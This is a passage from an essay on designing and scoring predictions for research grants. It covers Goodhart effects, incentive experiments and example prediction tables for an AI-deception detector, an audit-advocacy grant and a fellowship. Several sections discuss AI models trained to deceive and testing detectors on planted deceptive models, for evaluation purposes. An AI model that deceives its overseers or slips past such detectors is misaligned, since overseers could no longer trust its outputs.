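Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the best reward when a worker does some of both tasks and the employer can measure only one. If the measurement is exact, the formula reduces to:

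$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here *α* is the reward for an extra hour of measured work, *B*₁ is the value of that hour, and *B*₂ is the value of an extra hour of unmeasured work. The fraction, which comes from the worker's costs of effort, is how many hours of unmeasured work an extra measured hour displaces. Suppose an hour of milestone work is worth $100 and displaces half an hour of exploratory work worth $300 an hour. The best reward is then $100 − $150 = −$50, so the funder shouldn't reward the milestone at all. But if the milestone work makes the exploratory work easier, the fraction is negative and the funder should pay more than $100.

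They also suggest giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A funder could pay one group by results to build a collection of deceptive models for testing, and give another group a fixed grant to explore how detectors fail. This is hard in a team of three, where the same people do everything.

### Wording that is easy to satisfy

Reviewers in the Federation of American Scientists' pilot noticed that researchers could meet some of the milestones without accomplishing their purpose. One reviewer saw "a perverse incentive to create a vaguer milestone". The reviewer's example was a plan to screen tens of thousands of genes for interactions with phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and publish the promising results. The reviewer suggested splitting it into five parts: build the library of genes, confirm that they work under test conditions, test them against 20 phages,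 publish the results, and share the library.

As Wu explains, a loophole makes a milestone more likely to be met but less valuable, and reviewers couldn't tell whether to judge the milestone as worded or as intended. Suppose the intended result has a 30% chance and scores 8 on the pilot's doubling scale, for a utility of 256. The team has another 40% chance of meeting the wording through a loophole, which scores 4, for a utility of 16. The expected utility is 0.3 × 256 + 0.4 × 16, or about 83. A reviewer who multiplies the full 70% chance of meeting the wording by the utility of the intended result gets about 179, more than twice as much.

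Wu concludes that the funder's program manager or the reviewers should define the milestones, with or without the applicants' input, instead of leaving it to applicants alone. A manager who does this needs enough expertise to foresee the different ways of meeting each milestone. Expert help may still leave loopholes, since federation staff had helped define the milestones that reviewers criticized. The pilot also doesn't show that applicants exploit vague wording on purpose, because the people who wrote these proposals had no grant to win.

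Leaving the method open can be useful even when a milestone is strict about the result, because researchers may need to experiment to find the best technique. For example, another team planned to cut antibiotic resistance by 90% in one strain of bacteria in a 300-gallon fish tank. A reviewer pointed out that the team could switch to another strain, or another way of delivering the treatment, if its first choice proved too difficult.

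### Exaggerated chances

Suppose an applicant believes her detector has a 50% chance of passing an outside test but tells the funder 70%. Her expected Brier score worsens by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.29. If a full point of Brier score were worth $1,000 to her, the exaggeration would cost her $40. If it also raised her chance of winning a $1 million grant by even one percentage point, that increase would be worth $10,000.

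A funder can't realistically make the penalty large enough to prevent exaggeration. Suppose an applicant for a $1 million grant raises her chance of funding by 5 points for every 10 points she adds to her forecast, and a full point of Brier score costs her *S* dollars. Exaggerating by *d* gains her an expected $500,000 × *d* and costs her *S* × *d*² on average, so her best exaggeration is $250,000 / *S*. To limit that to 5 percentage points, the funder would have to set *S* at $5 million, five times the size of the grant. Even that is too low, because she pays the penalty only if she wins the grant.

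Once she has the grant, she may be tempted to understate her forecast instead if her renewal depends on exceeding it. An applicant who expects five laboratories to use her detector might promise ten in the proposal and then argue for a target of three in the grant agreement.

Open Philanthropy avoids the direct form of this problem by having its own grant investigators state the probabilities. Applicants still supply many of the facts behind those probabilities, so investigators should check the facts with people who don't depend on the grant.

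### The four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which pursuing a measure can break its connection with the goal:

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing good luck | The funder renews the teams that hit the most milestones, and some of them were lucky |
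| Extremal | A pattern among ordinary cases fails at the extremes | Detectors that score 85% on a standard test are better than those that score 70%, but one that scores 99.9% has mostly learned the quirks of the test |
| Causal | The funder's own action changes what the measure means | The funder pays a developer to run the detector, so its use no longer shows that the developer finds it useful |
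| Adversarial | Somebody with different aims exploits the measure | The team asks a friend's laboratory to run the detector once so that it counts as "used" |

Only the adversarial kind requires anyone to game the measure. In the simplest model of the regressional kind, the measure equals the true value plus random noise. If quality and luck vary equally among teams, teams that score 20 points above average will, on average, be only 10 points above average in quality. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no imperfect measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, because the funder can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high score. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the relationship between the measure and the true value changes abruptly.

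*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post about an earlier version of the list, objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be much use and that the regressional one doesn't resemble the original law. Manheim and Garrabrant do divide the adversarial category further, separating people who exploit a measure for purposes they already had from people who respond to a reward offered by the measure's owner. They call the second type a cobra effect, after a possibly invented story from colonial India, where the British paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A team that shifts its hours to the milestone to win a renewal produces a cobra effect.

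Pursuing a measure can be useless or actually harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal diverge by a very large amount. Harm is more likely when such gaps are fairly common, which is a reason to prefer measures that can't be wildly wrong. A team could inflate its detector's download count a thousandfold with a simple program, but it could hardly do the same with the number of AI developers who confirm in writing that they use the detector.

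### When the funder judges itself

Prieto worried about Goodhart's law partly because investigators choose and score their own predictions, and he noted that they might game them without realizing it.

Generous scoring can hide overconfidence. Suppose an investigator gives each of 100 claims a 70% chance and only 60 come true, so she is overconfident by 10 percentage points. If ten of the 40 failures are debatable and she marks them true, her calibration looks perfect. If she scores the claims while preparing to recommend a renewal, she has another reason to be generous, because failures would weaken her case.

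She can also influence some of the outcomes. If she gave renewal an 80% chance, as in one of Prieto's examples, her squared error would be 0.04 if the funder renewed the grant and 0.64 if it didn't. Her own recommendation largely decides whether the funder renews. She could instead predict the evidence that would justify a renewal, such as success in the outside test, or predict the recommendation of a colleague who hasn't seen her forecast.

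Open Philanthropy's staff showed little sign of gaming their scores. According to Prieto's slides, accuracy didn't seem to be improving over time, though it might have if investigators had learned to pick safe claims or score their own predictions generously. But little depended on those scores, so the record can't show how the same people would behave if promotions or grant budgets were at stake.

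### Payment by results in Indonesia

*Should Aid Reward Performance?* (Olken, Onishi and Wong, 2014) reports an experiment in Indonesia that tested what happens when future grants depend on measured results. The researchers randomly assigned 264 subdistricts, containing about 3,000 villages, to three groups. Villages in two groups received grants of roughly $10,000 a year for the health and education of mothers and children. In one of these groups, part of the next year's money depended on performance. The third group received no grants from the program.

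The government chose 12 indicators, such as vaccinations, prenatal visits and school attendance. From the second year, it put 20% of each incentivized subdistrict's money into a bonus pool. Village *v* received this share of the pool:

$$\text{share}_v = \frac{p_v}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad p_v = \sum_i w_i \max(y_{vi} - m_{vi},\, 0)$$

Here *y* is the village's result on indicator *i*, *m* is a minimum set at 70% of the predicted result, and *w* is the number of points for each achievement. For example, a birth with a trained attendant earned 100 points and weighing a child earned two. If 12 villages had $120,000 between them, the pool would be $24,000 and an equal share would be $2,000. A village with 15% of the points would get $3,600.

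After 18 months, the incentives had raised the eight health indicators by an average of 0.04 standard deviations compared with identical grants without incentives. This effect was small, but it was 0.07 in areas that had started with poor services. The incentives made no difference to education, perhaps because the first year's money arrived after the school year had begun. After 30 months, the health difference had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant, because villages without incentives had caught up.

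The researchers looked for several kinds of gaming and found almost none. Villages with incentives didn't falsify their vaccination or attendance records, which were more accurate because people were now using them. These villages also spent about a fifth less of their money on school supplies, but families were no less likely to receive them.

The worrying result concerned deaths in the first 28 days of life, which fell in the villages without incentives and were still lower after 30 months. In the villages with incentives, they had fallen at 18 months, but the improvement didn't last. Midwives may have made more of the visits that earned points and given worse care at each one, which would be the multitask problem. Or better prenatal care may have allowed some frail babies to survive to birth who would otherwise have been miscarried. Olken and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation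 was right.

In the earlier working paper version of *Should Aid Reward Performance?*, Olken, Onishi and Wong (2012) attributed 50–75% of the grants' total effect on the health indicators to the incentives and reported no harm to untargeted outcomes. In the published version, they drew the more modest conclusion that the incentives mostly brought the same gains sooner.

The experiment is unusually relevant to grantmaking because the reward was a larger grant for the village's next year of work, much like a renewal. Its design also limited the dangers, since only a fifth of the money depended on results. Olken and colleagues warn that stronger incentives might have done more harm. Many of the indicators were also close to the intended benefit. A vaccination, for example, protects a child directly, without the further work needed before a paper about a detector can protect anyone. Results can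 vary even between well-measured services. In a study of Rwandan clinics that Olken and colleagues cite, payments for performance increased births in clinics and preventive visits for young children but didn't increase vaccinations or the number of prenatal visits.

### Go/no-go milestones at ARPA-E

ARPA-E, an American agency that funds risky energy research, can end a project that misses important milestones. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), its awards averaged $2.3 million. Each research team agreed on technical milestones with a program director, who rated the project every quarter. Green meant the project was on track, yellow meant it had missed milestones but could recover, and red meant it had missed a go/no-go milestone, one important enough that missing it could end the project, and might not recover.

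In practice the agency stopped only 25 of the 440 completed projects early, or about 6%, and nearly all of those had a red rating at the end. But 34% of red projects improved to yellow or green by the next quarter. On average, projects ended with $200,000 and half a year more than originally planned.

Program directors also changed milestones in at least 45% of projects. When a team missed one, the director tried to find out why, and might then lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. When a team met its milestones too easily, the director might make later ones harder. Changing milestones gives a team less reason to aim for an outdated target, but a high success rate may then reflect easier milestones. A funder that manages grants this way should score its original prediction as written and keep the revised milestones separate.

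The National Academies cite work by the economist Gustavo Manso suggesting that payment by results and firm termination rules can suit research that makes small improvements to a known approach. Researchers looking for a new approach need a long time and a funder that tolerates early failures.

Using the agency's internal data, Goldstein and Kearney found in *Know when to fold 'em* (2020) that staff changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose budgets or timelines staff had cut were less likely to produce early results than other projects that ended up a similar size. Staff may have correctly identified weak projects, or the cuts may have disrupted good ones. Goldstein and Kearney believe that active management can make research funding more productive if the funder accepts a lot of risk at the start.

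That may be right, but neither study had a comparison group of similar projects without go/no-go milestones. The assessment also covers only the agency's first six years. The agency had funded more than 1,700 projects by March 2026, according to AAU (2026), an association of research universities that supports the agency. The National Academies have begun a new review.

### Defenses and their costs

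A funder can stop grantees from aiming at its predictions by keeping them private, as Coefficient Giving mostly does. But then grantees can't correct a mistaken prediction, such as one about a paper the team never planned to write, and outsiders can't check the funder's record. Publishing predictions after scoring them restores some openness, though grantees may learn from the old ones what the funder tends to measure. An investigator may also reveal a prediction early by emailing a team to ask whether it has hired two researchers yet. Even if the predictions stay secret, some grantees will still do well on them by luck.

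The funder could also promise that the predictions won't affect payment. This follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to use fixed payments, and it removes most of the reason to exaggerate or shift effort. But it weakens accountability, because a team that misses every milestone would keep its money, and donors could reasonably ask why the funder recorded the predictions. The promise is also hard to believe when a grant is up for renewal, since a responsible funder can't ignore what the team has achieved. ARPA-E's practice is a workable compromise. When a team misses a milestone, the program director hears its explanation and then decides what to do. Grantees must trust the director's judgment, which outsiders will find harder to check than a fixed rule.

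Having one person write the predictions and another score them makes the funder more accountable and takes some staff time. It helps counter generous scoring and self-fulfilling renewals but does little about grantees who chase a milestone. The scorer should usually be a colleague who can read the confidential file.

Using several measures helps if they cover work that the grantee would otherwise neglect. In the example of the 100 hours, adding a second count of papers would only strengthen the incentive to do milestone work, while an expert's opinion of the exploratory work would counteract it. Each new measure means more reporting for the grantee, and a mixed result is harder to explain to the public. If a village does well on seven of 12 indicators, an outsider can't easily tell whether the grant succeeded.

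Finally, the funder can announce a list of measures and draw one at random when the work is finished. Suppose the team in grant A knows the funder will judge either its milestone work or its exploratory work, with equal probability. If the chance of a good verdict on each equals the hours spent on it, as before, the team's overall chance is (*a* + *b*) / 2, which is 50% for any split. The team then has no reason to depart from an even split, and the impact returns to 50.

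The process can stay mostly open, because the funder can publish the list and hold the draw in public. But the funder must be able to judge whichever task it draws, and a careful review of exploratory work may take an expert several days. The team may also feel cheated if it did excellent work on the task the funder didn't draw, and outsiders will learn nothing about that work. For a small grant, it would be cheaper to put a few essential milestones in the grant agreement, where everyone can see them, and keep the other predictions private for the funder to learn from.

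## Which predictions suit AI safety research and governance grants?

The most informative predictions for these grants are about whether a method works on AI models built after the grant, and whether an AI developer changes its conduct because of the work. The final benefit is harder to predict here than in most fields, because it is often a catastrophe that doesn't happen, and informed people disagree about whether the danger is a few years or several decades away. The tests, policies and laws named in a prediction may also change before it resolves.

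### When success means that nothing happens

If deception detectors like the one in grant A prevent every disaster, the world will look much as it would if deceptive AI had never been dangerous. Suppose the investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that detectors work. She puts the risk of a catastrophe from deceptive AI by 2040 at 10% if they work and 20% if they don't. If 2040 arrives without a catastrophe, her estimate that they work rises to only 53% by Bayes' rule (0.45 / 0.85).

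Counting smaller incidents doesn't solve the problem. Reports of deceptive models could rise because models are getting worse or because detectors are getting better, so a prediction of fewer reports might fail in the year the detector starts to work. Audits can also increase the number of reported problems, since the first auditors will probably find faults that developers have had for years.

The investigator can avoid this by predicting results on planted cases. A tester trains ten models to deceive, leaves ten others alone and asks the team to identify the deceptive ones. Because the tester knows how many models are deceptive, finding more of them can only mean better detection. The main weakness is that planted deception may be easier to find than deception a model learned by accident.

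### Benchmarks, policies and laws that change

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the set saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A two-year grant that began at the launch would still have had ten months left.

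The two scores also come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected edition, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems. Suppose a funder had predicted in July 2025 that an AI system would score at least 90% by the end of 2026. That prediction is true on the corrected edition. A judge who used the original 50 problems and counted the seven missing ones as failures would mark it false, because no system could score above 86%. The investigator needs to say at the start whether corrected editions count.

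Developers may also stop using a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, and for a time every major developer competed on it. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 after an audit. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that the company found leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked, but it had picked problems that models often failed, so the share for the whole benchmark is probably lower. If a prediction depends on a developer reporting a score, it should describe the ability the funder cares about and let the judge choose a replacement test.

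Company policies are no more stable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous AI capabilities, once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A prediction that Anthropic would still have a Responsible Scaling Policy that summer would have come true, even if the funder had cared only about the pledge. What a company does can also differ from what its policy requires. In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. An investigator should therefore save a copy of the policy she has in mind, quote the relevant clause, and write separate predictions about the text and the company's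 conduct.

### What AI safety funders publish about success

Few AI safety funders publish probabilities. Open Philanthropy recorded a 50% forecast for Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but its write-ups of several other early AI grants contain follow-up questions or conditions for renewal instead, and most of these depend on somebody's opinion.

Open Philanthropy gave $525,000 to Ought, a nonprofit that studied how machine learning could help people think through hard questions. *Ought — General Support* (2018) describes academic papers as "a bonus" and explains that renewal would depend mainly on research progress that impressed the funder and its technical advisors. A prediction about papers would therefore not have tested the case for the grant. For a $1,337,600 grant to the Stanford professor Percy Liang, Open Philanthropy planned to consider its advisors' view of his work,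 his next steps and how well the program had brought students into the field. Liang thought verifiable progress on his technical topics was possible, though their relevance to catastrophic risk would be much harder to evaluate.

Opinions like these depend on who gives them. In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed five results from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did mathematical research on AI safety. Overall, the four technical advisors and eight outside reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. MIRI had predicted this and warned that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, which would mean the review couldn't distinguish the two cases. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year but gave it $500,000 for one year.

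In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. A main reason, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), was a very positive review from one outstanding machine learning researcher. Most of the funder's advisors were still skeptical. The outcome of a 2016 prediction about how a later panel would rate MIRI could have depended on whether that researcher was on the panel. An investigator who predicts a panel's verdict should therefore specify how the funder will choose the panel.

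Some of the published questions are about steps that the funder itself doubted would have much effect. In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 to the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI and other global risks and was planning a campaign for universities to stop investing in nuclear weapons producers. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support* proposes asking whether the campaign received media coverage and whether any investors showed interest in divesting. But the funder suspected that even a successful campaign would be only weakly linked to attitudes on nuclear policy, so good answers to those questions would barely have changed its estimate of the impact.

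The same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, increased its technical AI safety funding from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) explains that it has no single theory of how to make AI go well and spreads its money across work that seems useful in many possible futures. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a staff member describes learning from what past grants achieved and from private information about grantees. Coefficient Giving keeps most of its grant forecasts private, so outsiders can't check which of these grants it expected to succeed.

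The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the £27 million Alignment Project, whose backers include several AI developers and ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists the criteria it used to narrow more than 800 applications to 101: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team. These criteria describe a good proposal, but the announcement doesn't define success for a finished project. Shortlisted applicants worked with AISI staff on their "theory of change", or causal chain. Grantees must also report on milestones to receive their monthly payments, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. These theories of change and milestones could be the basis for public predictions, but the announcement includes neither the milestones nor any probabilities.

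Manifund, a website that lets chosen individuals give away donors' money, looks back at its successes instead. *Regranting in 2026* reports that a $143,000 grant in August 2023 helped start Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the program's value because a few grants do most of the good. That may be true, but the $160 million grant is another funder's prediction of impact, which nobody has yet observed. Readers would also need to know how many early grants failed.

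### Predictions for grant A

Suppose the funder pays grant A, for the deception detector, in January 2027. The predictions below leave out probabilities, which the investigator would add. The funder's head of research judges each one unless its row names someone else.

| Prediction | Source | How it could come true without benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **A1. Output.** By December 31, 2028, the team will give a working detector and its test results to at least three outside groups. | Written confirmation from the groups | The detector works only on the models the team used to build it. |
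| **A2. Replication.** By June 30, 2029, a group that shares no staff with the team will use the detector to catch at least 80% of planted deceptive answers while flagging at most one honest answer in 1,000. | The group's report | Planted deception is easier to find than the real kind. |
| **A3. New models.** By December 31, 2029, the detector will meet the same standard on a model released after the team finished the design, and will catch more deception than an AI model that only reads the answers. | A report by a tester whom the funder pays | The new model is a close relative of an old one. |
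| **A4. Uptake.** By December 31, 2030, a developer that has never funded the team will report running the detector as part of a published safety evaluation. | The evaluation | The developer runs it for show, or drops a better check because the result looks reassuring. |
| **A5. Useful failure.** If the detector fails A2 or A3, the team will publish the failure within six months, and by December 31, 2030 a developer or another funder will change its plans because of it. | The publication, and a dated statement from whoever changed plans | A programming error caused the failure, and people abandon a good idea. |
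| **A6. Outcome.** By December 31, 2031, a developer will correct or withhold a model because of the detector's warning. | A vote of five outside experts who can see confidential evidence | The warning was a false alarm. |

A2 sets a strict limit on false alarms because a looser one would let a useless detector pass. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. A detector that catches 80% of deceptive answers and flags 5% of honest ones will raise about 50 false alarms for every 0.8 deceptive answers it catches, so fewer than 2% of its warnings will be right. If it instead flags one honest answer in 1,000, about 44% of its warnings will be right. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is no higher than one in 1,000, the tester would need about 3,000 honest answers without a single false alarm.

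A3 prevents the team from succeeding only on models no longer in use, or from adjusting the detector to suit the test. The judge needs a rule for choosing the new model, because the team could otherwise wait for an easy one. The detector reads a model's internal numbers, which outsiders can normally see only if the developer publishes them. The rule might therefore be to consider models released with those numbers in the six months after the team finishes, and to test the strongest according to a ranking the investigator names in advance.

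A4 excludes developers that have funded the team, since a company has a reason to advertise research it paid for. This restriction matters in AI safety, where Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all back the Alignment Project, OpenAI with £5.6 million. Strict rules about publication can also miss real use, as FutureSearch found with Transluce's tools. The investigator could add a second version of A4 that accepts a developer's confidential confirmation, and the gap between the two would show how much use the public record misses.

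#### A negative result that counts as success

Without A5, the funder would record a clear refutation of the detector as several failures. Yet a developer that was about to rely on such detectors would be safer if it knew they didn't work. The team would also have less reason to hide a negative result if the funder had said before the work began that it could count as a success.

A5 requires somebody to change plans, because most failed projects are just failures. It is annulled if the detector passes both tests. The investigator can then work out the chance that the grant produces either a working detector or a useful failure. With *W* for passing both tests and *F* for a useful failure:

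$$P(W \text{ or } F) = P(W) + [1 - P(W)]\,P(F \mid \text{not } W)$$

For exploratory research, the second term may be the larger one.

### Predictions for grant B

Policy grants take more steps to have an effect, and most of those steps come after the grant ends. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, typically offered grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one to two years. Under the Illinois measure SB 315, audits of AI developers begin in 2028. A funder that paid a group for two years from early 2026 to advocate for such a measure would have to decide whether to renew the grant before seeing much of the audits.

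Grant B, which presses for independent audits, starts in January 2027. Suppose that its state isn't Illinois.

| Prediction | Source | How it could come true without benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **B1. Memo.** By September 30, 2027, the group will publish a memo with draft legal text for an audit rule. | The memo | No legislator reads it. |
| **B2. Bill text.** By June 30, 2028, a bill in the state will contain a named clause that appears in the memo but not in SB 315 or any earlier bill in the state. | The legislature's record | A legislator adds the clause as a courtesy, and the bill dies. |
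| **B3. Law.** By December 31, 2029, the state will require independent safety audits of the largest AI developers. | The state's official publication of laws and rules | The audits duplicate those in Illinois, or the law would have passed anyway. |
| **B4. Audits.** By December 31, 2031, outside auditors will have completed audits of at least three developers under the law. | The regulator's register, or the auditors' confirmation | The auditors check paperwork and never test a safeguard. |
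| **B5. Conduct.** By December 31, 2032, a developer will delay a release, retrain a model or add a safeguard because of an audit finding. | A vote of three experts who can compare the finding with the developer's earlier plans | The developer had already planned the change, or the change makes no difference to safety. |
| **B6. Contribution.** Within six months of the law's adoption, at least two of three people involved in drafting or fighting it will name the group among its main influences without prompting. | Interviews by somebody who works for neither the funder nor the group | The group was influential, but the law is too weak to matter. |

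B4, B5 and B6 all depend on the law in B3, so the judge annuls them if the state never adopts it. Otherwise a single defeat in the legislature would count as four failures.

#### Why the law alone doesn't credit the group

Other states can copy the text of SB 315. This makes B3 more likely to come true, but it also raises the chance that the state would have adopted a law without the group. B3 might therefore come true even though the grant contributed less than the investigator had expected.

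B2 is meant to provide evidence of the group's own influence. If the group's memo recommends yearly audits and the bill requires them, the drafters could have taken the idea from anyone. A match would be much better evidence if the memo recommended letting auditors interview a developer's staff without their managers present, and no earlier text included this. Even then, a legislator's office may have suggested the clause to the group, so the judge should ask both the group and the office for dated drafts. The interviews in B6 should include an opponent of the law, who has less reason to be polite about the group.

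Even a law that the group clearly caused may add little. The largest developers sell their products nationwide, so an audit in Illinois may already cover the same company and model. The company could then send the Illinois report to a second regulator, and B4 would come true without any new examination. To prevent this, the investigator could count only audits that examine something the Illinois ones leave out.

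SB 315 can also help the funder, because its audits should produce evidence earlier. An investigator could write one more prediction, to be shared by every grant that presses for audits:

> By December 31, 2029, at least one AI developer will delay a release, retrain a model or add a safeguard because of an audit under Illinois SB 315.

The result would arrive three years before B5's. If the first audits change nothing, the funder should lower its estimate for grant B before the group's own state has audited anyone. It could also ask the group to press for stronger audits, which might be more useful than another law like the first.

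The chain doesn't cover everything a policy grant can achieve. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Open Philanthropy says its hopes include better-informed advice for governments and more capable people working on AI policy. A group might lose in the legislature but train an analyst who later runs the regulator. If the case for the grant includes that possibility, the set needs a prediction about it.

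### Predictions for a training fellowship

Training programs can look unpromising when a funder first supports them. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, was a student side project when it received its first $250,000 from Coefficient Giving in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs cohorts of around 100 and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, according to Coefficient Giving. A prediction about the size of the second cohort would have given little indication of this growth.

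The 80% doesn't measure the program's effect, because MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants and those it accepts may well have entered the field anyway. If 60% of the applicants who narrowly missed a place also found such work, the program's effect would be closer to 20 percentage points than to 80.

Suppose a funder pays for a new fellowship with 40 places in the summer of 2027:

| Prediction | Source | How it could come true without benefit |
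|---|---|---|
| **C1. Completion.** By September 30, 2027, at least 36 fellows will finish the program. | The program's records | The fellows learn little. |
| **C2. Work.** By March 31, 2028, three outside researchers who don't know the authors' names will rate at least ten fellows' projects as worth building on. | The researchers' ratings | The mentors did most of the work. |
| **C3. Jobs.** On December 31, 2028, at least 20 fellows will spend most of their working time on reducing risks from advanced AI. | A survey, checked against employers' job descriptions | They would have found the same jobs without the program. |
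| **C4. Comparison.** On that date, the share of fellows in such work will be at least 15 points higher than among the 40 applicants who came closest to winning a place. | The same survey, sent to both groups | The fellows take jobs that the other applicants would have done equally well. |
| **C5. Lasting contribution.** By December 31, 2031, at least five fellows will have led work that an AI developer, regulator or outside research group uses. | Public documents or users' confirmation | The users would have relied on something just as good. |
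| **C6. Worry.** On December 31, 2028, more than five fellows will have jobs that mainly make AI models more capable. | The survey and job descriptions | Not applicable, since a "true" verdict is bad news |

C4 is the most informative row and the hardest to settle. With 40 people in each group, chance typically moves the difference by about ten points, so the funder should combine several cohorts before drawing a conclusion. The program must also rank its rejected applicants during selection and ask their permission to contact them later. The fellows were probably a little stronger to begin with, which would make the program look better than it was.

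The funder should settle the definition of "reducing risks from advanced AI" before the survey, preferably with a dozen examples of jobs that do and don't count. Otherwise the program may count anyone at an AI company whose job title includes "safety".

### Branching on fast or slow AI progress

Two of Open Philanthropy's early grants depended on very different assumptions about the speed of AI progress. Its advisors agreed that MIRI's theoretical work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, produced transformative AI within 20 years. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, partly because it thought OpenAI would probably be an extraordinarily important organization if transformative AI came that soon (*OpenAI General Support*, 2017). A single probability of success for either grant would have combined a judgment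 about the grantee with a judgment about the speed of AI progress.

An investigator can separate the two by making a prediction for each case. Suppose she thinks an AI developer has a 40% chance of using grant A's detector if progress is fast, because developers will be looking urgently for safeguards. She puts the chance at 8% if progress is slow. She also gives even odds that progress will be fast, so her overall estimate is 24%:

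$$0.5 \times 40\% + 0.5 \times 8\% = 24\%$$

A colleague who accepts both conditional estimates but gives fast progress only a 20% chance arrives at about 14%. Without the branches, the two forecasters could end up arguing about the detector, when they disagree only about how likely fast progress is.

#### Choosing the trigger

Defining "fast" is the hard part. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes half the time. The trigger could use this measure, but the CEO's letter notes that METR is struggling to continue the series because AI systems are exhausting its tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If the investigator defined fast progress as a measured time horizon of one month, her trigger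 might never be settled, even if AI systems could do a month's work.

A panel is less precise but more likely to survive. The trigger might read:

> In January 2029, five AI researchers with no connection to the grant will judge whether AI systems do most of the research work at a leading developer with little human direction. Progress is fast if at least three judge that they do, and slow otherwise.

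Forecasts from the expert panel that Open Philanthropy funded could help an investigator estimate the chance of such a trigger. If the funder used the same trigger for all its AI grants, it would have less work to do and could compare the grants.

The branches can differ in their claims as well as their probabilities, because a different result may matter in each:

| Grant | If progress is fast | If progress is slow |
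|---|---|---|
| A: detecting deception | A developer runs the detector before a major release by the end of 2029, even if the team has published nothing. | By the end of 2032, outsiders show that it works on three successive generations of models. |
| B: independent audits | A developer lets outside auditors examine its most capable model by the end of 2029, with or without a law. | By the end of 2032, audits under a state law change a developer's conduct. |
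| Training fellowship | At least ten fellows work on safety at an AI developer or a government body by the end of 2029. | At least ten fellows lead research or policy projects of their own by the end of 2032. |

In January 2029 the judge annuls the column that doesn't apply. Annulment can give forecasters in a decision market a reason to lie, but it doesn't give the investigator one because she can't influence the speed of AI progress.

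Because of branching, only half of the predictions in the table will ever produce a score. Branching is therefore worthwhile only where the speed of progress would change the probability or the claim a lot. A prediction that a team will hire two researchers this year, for example, doesn't need branches.

A funder can use the slow and fast columns to plan grants as well as to score predictions. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving set a goal of being ready to respond faster if AI develops quickly, and a staff member now leads that work. If fast progress would make most of a grant's value depend on the work being used by 2029, the investigator might offer more money at once instead of spreading it over four years.

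### Work that may also advance capabilities

Some grants meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful, and a prediction about progress may not distinguish the two effects. One project in the Alignment Project tests a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford hope it will make the results of training easier to predict and steer. They will test whether a technical change speeds up training and improves performance, and whether greater predictability helps them steer training towards safer models (AISI). A funder should write separate predictions for these results, because faster training would be useful to every developer, but the alignment grant is meant to improve steering.

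The OpenAI grant raised the same problem on a larger scale. Most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee safety. One of its follow-up questions was whether OpenAI was still a leading AI research group. A "yes" would be good news if the partnership was influencing OpenAI, and possibly bad news if it wasn't.

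The funder also planned to ask whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in OpenAI's activities, which comes much closer to the case for the grant. An investigator could have turned that question into a prediction:

> By March 31, 2020, two of three judges with no ties to either organization will identify at least two safety decisions that OpenAI made differently because of the partnership.

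Independent judges would have mattered because, as Open Philanthropy disclosed, two of its technical advisors were OpenAI researchers who lived in the same house as Karnofsky.

In 2026 a commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* called the grant "fairly terrible" in hindsight and asked for a public account of what went wrong. One comment without evidence doesn't settle whether the grant was a mistake. In 2017 the funder said the grant was so large partly because it was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of very large impact. A bad outcome alone therefore wouldn't show that the funder had misjudged the odds. But it published no probability, so readers can't tell how small a chance it had in mind.

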